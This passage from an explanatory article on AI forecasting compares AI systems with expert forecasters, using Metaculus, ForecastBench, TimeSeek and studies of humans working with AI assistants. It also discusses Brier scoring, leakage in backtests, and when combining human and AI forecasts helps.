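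| What the forecaster does | Such events happen 80% of the time | Such events happen 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Moves to 0.8 after day 10 | 0.178 | 0.274 |
| Moves to 0.8 after day 30 | 0.214 | 0.262 |
| Moves to 0.7 after day 10 | 0.186 | 0.250 |

Adopting the AI's forecast improves the expected Brier score if such events happen more than 65% of the time. The threshold is halfway between 0.5 and 0.8 because the forecast closer to the true frequency has the better expected score. The date of adoption doesn't affect the threshold, only how many days the gain or loss lasts, so adopting the forecast after day 10 doubles the gain or loss compared with adopting it after day 30.

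Unlike a player deciding whether to buzz, the forecaster can also move part of the way toward the AI's forecast. Moving to 0.7 gets most of the gain if the AI is well calibrated and loses nothing if such events happen 60% of the time.

If revising takes effort, forecasters again have a reason to hold back. When 0.8 is the right probability, moving there from 0.5 improves the expected score by 0.09 a day. That improves the final score by 0.072 with 40 of the 50 days left, but by only 0.009 with five days left. A busy forecaster should therefore need a stronger reason to revise late in a question, whereas a quizbowl player with a rival usually needs less evidence as time runs out. Someone who uses the forecast to make a decision they can't reverse, such as selling a company, also faces a problem much more like deciding when to buzz.

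Averaging a forecaster's daily scores can reward dishonest forecasts if a question closes as soon as the event happens. Suppose a 50-day question asks about an event that has a 50% chance of happening on day 20 and otherwise won't happen. The first 20 days make up the whole average if the event happens, but only 40% of it if the event doesn't, since the question then stays open for another 30 days, when the forecaster can safely say 0%. A forecaster who believes the chance is 50% therefore gets the best expected score by saying 71% for the first 20 days. Dividing the total score by the planned 50 days in both cases removes this incentive.

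### How AI forecasters compare with experts

Whether to move towards the AI depends on how accurate it is, and AI forecasters have improved very quickly. Metaculus runs tournaments in which ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and a large number of AI bots answer the same questions. It picks the ten best bots by their results on other questions, and combines each group's forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions. The next table shows how the bot team did against the Pros, where zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means that the Pros did better:

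| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | roughly −6.6 to 6.1 |

The scores are logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that if the Pros gave the actual outcome a probability of 70%, the bots gave it about 57%. At −0.3, the bots would have given it 69.8%. The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval follows from the reported p-value of 0.935. The two teams were about equally accurate, but the tournament was too small to rule out a moderate lead for either.

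This result applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 in the summer. Four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, although Pros held six of the top ten places in summer, down from nine in spring. Someone who wants to defer to an AI needs its record on earlier questions, as quizbowl teams did when they drafted AIs they knew only by nickname.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. It projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters,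 according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The p-values ranged from 0.14 to 0.41, so each system's shortfall could easily be luck, but it could also reflect a small real gap. The superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a frozen human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

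Questions that resolve quickly also enter the results first. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the resolved questions lean towards the shortest time horizons. In July, 17 systems ranked above superforecasters on the benchmark's preliminary leaderboard, but systems typically appear there about ten days after submission, once enough questions have resolved. Those results provide little evidence about forecasts made six months ahead, when an accurate early answer would be most valuable.

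The best AI systems also rank near the top in other results. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, in August 2026. De Neufville works with one of the companies that build such agents. Alexander (2026) concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. It is less clear how well they do on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

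Metaculus's team comparison uses "spot" scores, which count only the forecast standing at one moment. A bot that reached the right probability weeks before the Pros would get no credit for being early. To find out when an AI is worth following, researchers have to test its forecasts at several points while a question is open.

### Early and late in a question's life

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 yes-or-no markets from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money on events. The models forecast each market at five points between its opening and its close. They could search the web for pages from before each date, but they couldn't see the price of a "yes" contract, which serves as the crowd's probability.

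The researchers measured each model's skill relative to the price. A score of 0.10 means that the model's Brier score was 10% lower (better) than the market's, and −0.10 means that it was 10% higher. Half of the models appear here:

| Model | Just after opening | 25% of the way | Halfway | 75% of the way | Just before close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.17 | +0.06 | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.83 |
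| Kimi-k2.5 | +0.12 | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.58 | −0.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.09 | −0.10 | −0.34 | −0.60 | −0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.08 | −0.25 | −0.37 | −0.51 | −0.73 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.13 | −0.40 | −0.96 | −1.02 | −1.33 |

Four of the ten models beat the market price at the opening, but none came close to it at the end. *WorldReasoner* (2026) found that the accuracy of three models rose from 62–65% in the first third of a question's life to 77–80% a day before it resolved. But the crowd improves faster, because traders react quickly to news. In the emergency records, o1's lead over the first physician shrank for a similar reason.

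Relative scores can also exaggerate the late gap between Claude and the market. If the market's Brier score just before closing is 0.02, Claude's relative score of −0.83 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.037. Following Claude instead of the price at that point would be a mistake, but it would reduce accuracy only slightly.

Following Claude worked best in markets where the crowd was unsure. Lee and colleagues looked at the 303 forecasts that differed from the market price by more than 20 points. Claude beat the price 81% of the time when the price was within 10 points of 50%, but only 20% of the time when it was below 10% or above 90%. When the AI disagrees with a confident crowd, a forecaster should usually side with the crowd.

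However, a much simpler forecaster might also have done well on the uncertain markets. Overall, 73% of the markets resolved "no". If that was also true of markets priced near 50%, someone who always forecast a 27% chance of "yes" would have had a skill score of about 0.21 on them, compared with Claude's 0.30. The researchers also give no confidence intervals, and the same market can appear up to five times among the disagreements.

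The test may have given the models an unfair advantage at the opening, too. Lee and colleagues kept only markets that resolved after October 2025, the latest date covered by any model's training data, so that no model could have memorised an outcome. But half of the markets were open for 89 days or more, and one for 337. If a market opened in May, the training data of a model trained on news up to August would include three months of events that hadn't happened when the market opened. GPT-5.2 did better at the opening without web search (+0.13) than with it (+0.09), so fresh news can't explain its early lead. Thin trading in new markets could explain it, as could information about later events in the training data.

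Information about the outcome can leak into any backtest, a test in which a model "forecasts" events that have already happened. In *LEAF* (2026), models' stock price forecasts looked artificially accurate for a period before their training cut-offs. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites evidence that models told to "forget" later events don't behave as if they had never known them. *AI forecasting in 2026* rejects backtests as conclusive evidence that any bot has matched superforecasters.

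Forecasts on live questions avoid this problem. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a live benchmark, shows the same pattern, with some models beating the market when the outcome was far off and the market overtaking them as the outcome approached. Leaks therefore probably don't fully explain the models' early advantage, although its size remains uncertain.

### Forecasters with an AI assistant

An accurate AI helps a person only if the person uses it well. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested this with 991 people recruited online (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). Each person answered six numerical questions that would resolve more than five weeks later, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident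 and neglect base rates. A control group had a weaker model that wouldn't make forecasts.

Average error was 24% lower with the careful assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the biased one. The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant, and one question about Bitcoin's computing power strongly affected that difference. Without that question, error was 41% lower with the careful assistant and 29% lower with the biased one.

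People may have benefited from the biased assistant partly because they didn't believe everything it told them. When the researchers asked it directly about sea arrivals, its estimate was 471% too high. Yet the people who used it did about as well on that question as the control group. They could also ask it for arguments, background, or feedback on their own estimates, which might help even when the assistant's number was wrong.

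The experiment took place in a single session, and people could consult the assistant whenever they liked. The experiment therefore can't show whether they would have adopted the assistant's forecasts earlier or later as news arrived. GPT-4 Turbo is also far behind current forecasting systems, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, used newer models and live questions from Polymarket, another prediction market. In this pilot study, people worked in teams of three, with or without AI, but each gave their own forecasts. Ming then sorted those with AI by how they had used it:

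| Forecaster | People | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly took the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

Ming concludes that curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to see other perspectives determine who benefits from AI. But the people chose their own ways of working, so the rows don't show what would happen if someone changed their approach. The 42 people with AI scored 0.136 on average, only slightly better than the 0.147 without it. The AI alone scored far better, so these people would have done better on average by copying it.

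There are also reasons to doubt the details. The people who checked their own guesses scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Those who reasoned with the AI scored almost the same as the market, which they could have done by looking up the price. Ming removed one person with a negative Brier score, an impossible value that suggests an error in the data. The narrow confidence interval for people without AI implies that their individual scores typically differed by only about 0.01, which is surprisingly little given that teams answered different random sets of ten questions.

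Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, measured how much people revise their forecasts after seeing advice. In an online game, 69 people forecast quantities for a city government, saw numerical advice and then gave a final forecast. When the advice came from two AIs, people gave about a third of the weight to their own first forecast and the rest to the advice. If people treat probabilities the same way, a forecaster at 0.5 who sees two AIs' forecasts of 0.8 would move to 0.7, the cautious option in the earlier example. But each person revised only once, with no new evidence apart from the advice.

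No study appears to have randomised when forecasters see an AI's forecast. A tournament could do this quite easily, since it already records every revision. It could show the AI's forecast to some people when a question opens and to others halfway through, and keep updating it for both groups. Researchers could then use time-averaged scores to measure how much early access helps, and whether people who form their own view first are slower to give it up.

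### Whether people still improve on the AI

A person doesn't have to choose between their own forecast and the AI's, because averaging the two may beat both. Let $A$ be the AI's Brier score, $H$ the person's, and $D$ the average squared difference between their forecasts. The Brier score of the average forecast is

$$\frac{A+H}{2} - \frac{D}{4}.$$

The average is better than the AI alone when $D > 2(H-A)$. If the two are equally accurate, any disagreement makes the average better than either. If the AI's score is better by 0.02, their forecasts must typically differ by more than 20 percentage points. With the scores from Ming's pilot, 0.055 for the AI and 0.147 for people without it, they would typically have to differ by more than 43 points. At those scores, giving the person a small weight instead of half could help once the difference passed 30 points.

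The early evidence for combining human and machine forecasts came from competitions between people and machines much weaker than today's. Schoenegger and colleagues describe SAGE, a system built for the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which a US intelligence research agency ran. SAGE combined people's forecasts with statistical projections and beat a human-only baseline, which shows that machines could improve on people's forecasts. Now that AI has caught up with experts, it matters more whether people can improve on the AI's.

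*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple way to combine yes-or-no judgments. A person and an AI answer independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. If each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 75% of the time and all errors are independent, this method is right 80.5% of the time. In this example, the AI would do better alone if it were right more than about 84.5% of the time. Across six datasets, two of them on geopolitical forecasting, the method beat a majority vote of three people by up to 10 percentage points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. Because this comparison is with people, it doesn't establish that the method beats the AI alone.

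The Metaculus results allow a rough estimate of how much experts add to the bots' forecasts. In spring 2026, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots had some larger wins, so the teams sometimes disagreed. The spread of the scores suggests that averaging the two teams' forecasts would have beaten the bots by about one point and roughly matched the Pros. One point is the difference between giving the actual outcome 70% and giving it 70.7%. Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so for most questions the improvement wouldn't be worth the money or the wait.

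People might add more to an AI's forecasts if the AI made different mistakes from theirs. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes prompts that tell a model to predict whether human forecasts will be too high or too low and to adjust its own in the opposite direction. This could make the average of the human and AI forecasts more accurate, but someone who used the AI's forecast alone might do worse.

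All of these calculations assume that the AI hasn't already used the human forecast, but many systems have. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes an experiment in which models' accuracy improved by 17% to 28% after they were given the median human forecast. In an early ForecastBench comparison cited by *Foresight Arena* (2026), the best models had a Brier score of about 0.122 on market questions with the crowd's forecast and 0.136 without it.

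Most of an AI's apparent forecasting skill can come from the crowd's forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench's entrants on market questions with the market prices they had received as input. Of the 527 entrants, 442 scored worse than they would have by copying the price, and none reliably beat it after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it, so their similar scores on market questions may partly reflect the price that both had seen. The best AI systems have also matched superforecasters on the benchmark's other questions, which come from data series such as economic statistics and have no market price to copy. Metaculus also hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots, so the bots can't copy them.

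A forecaster who has already read the market price may double count it when using an AI forecast that started from that price. If the price is 70% and the AI answers 72%, its answer supports only a small move from 70%.
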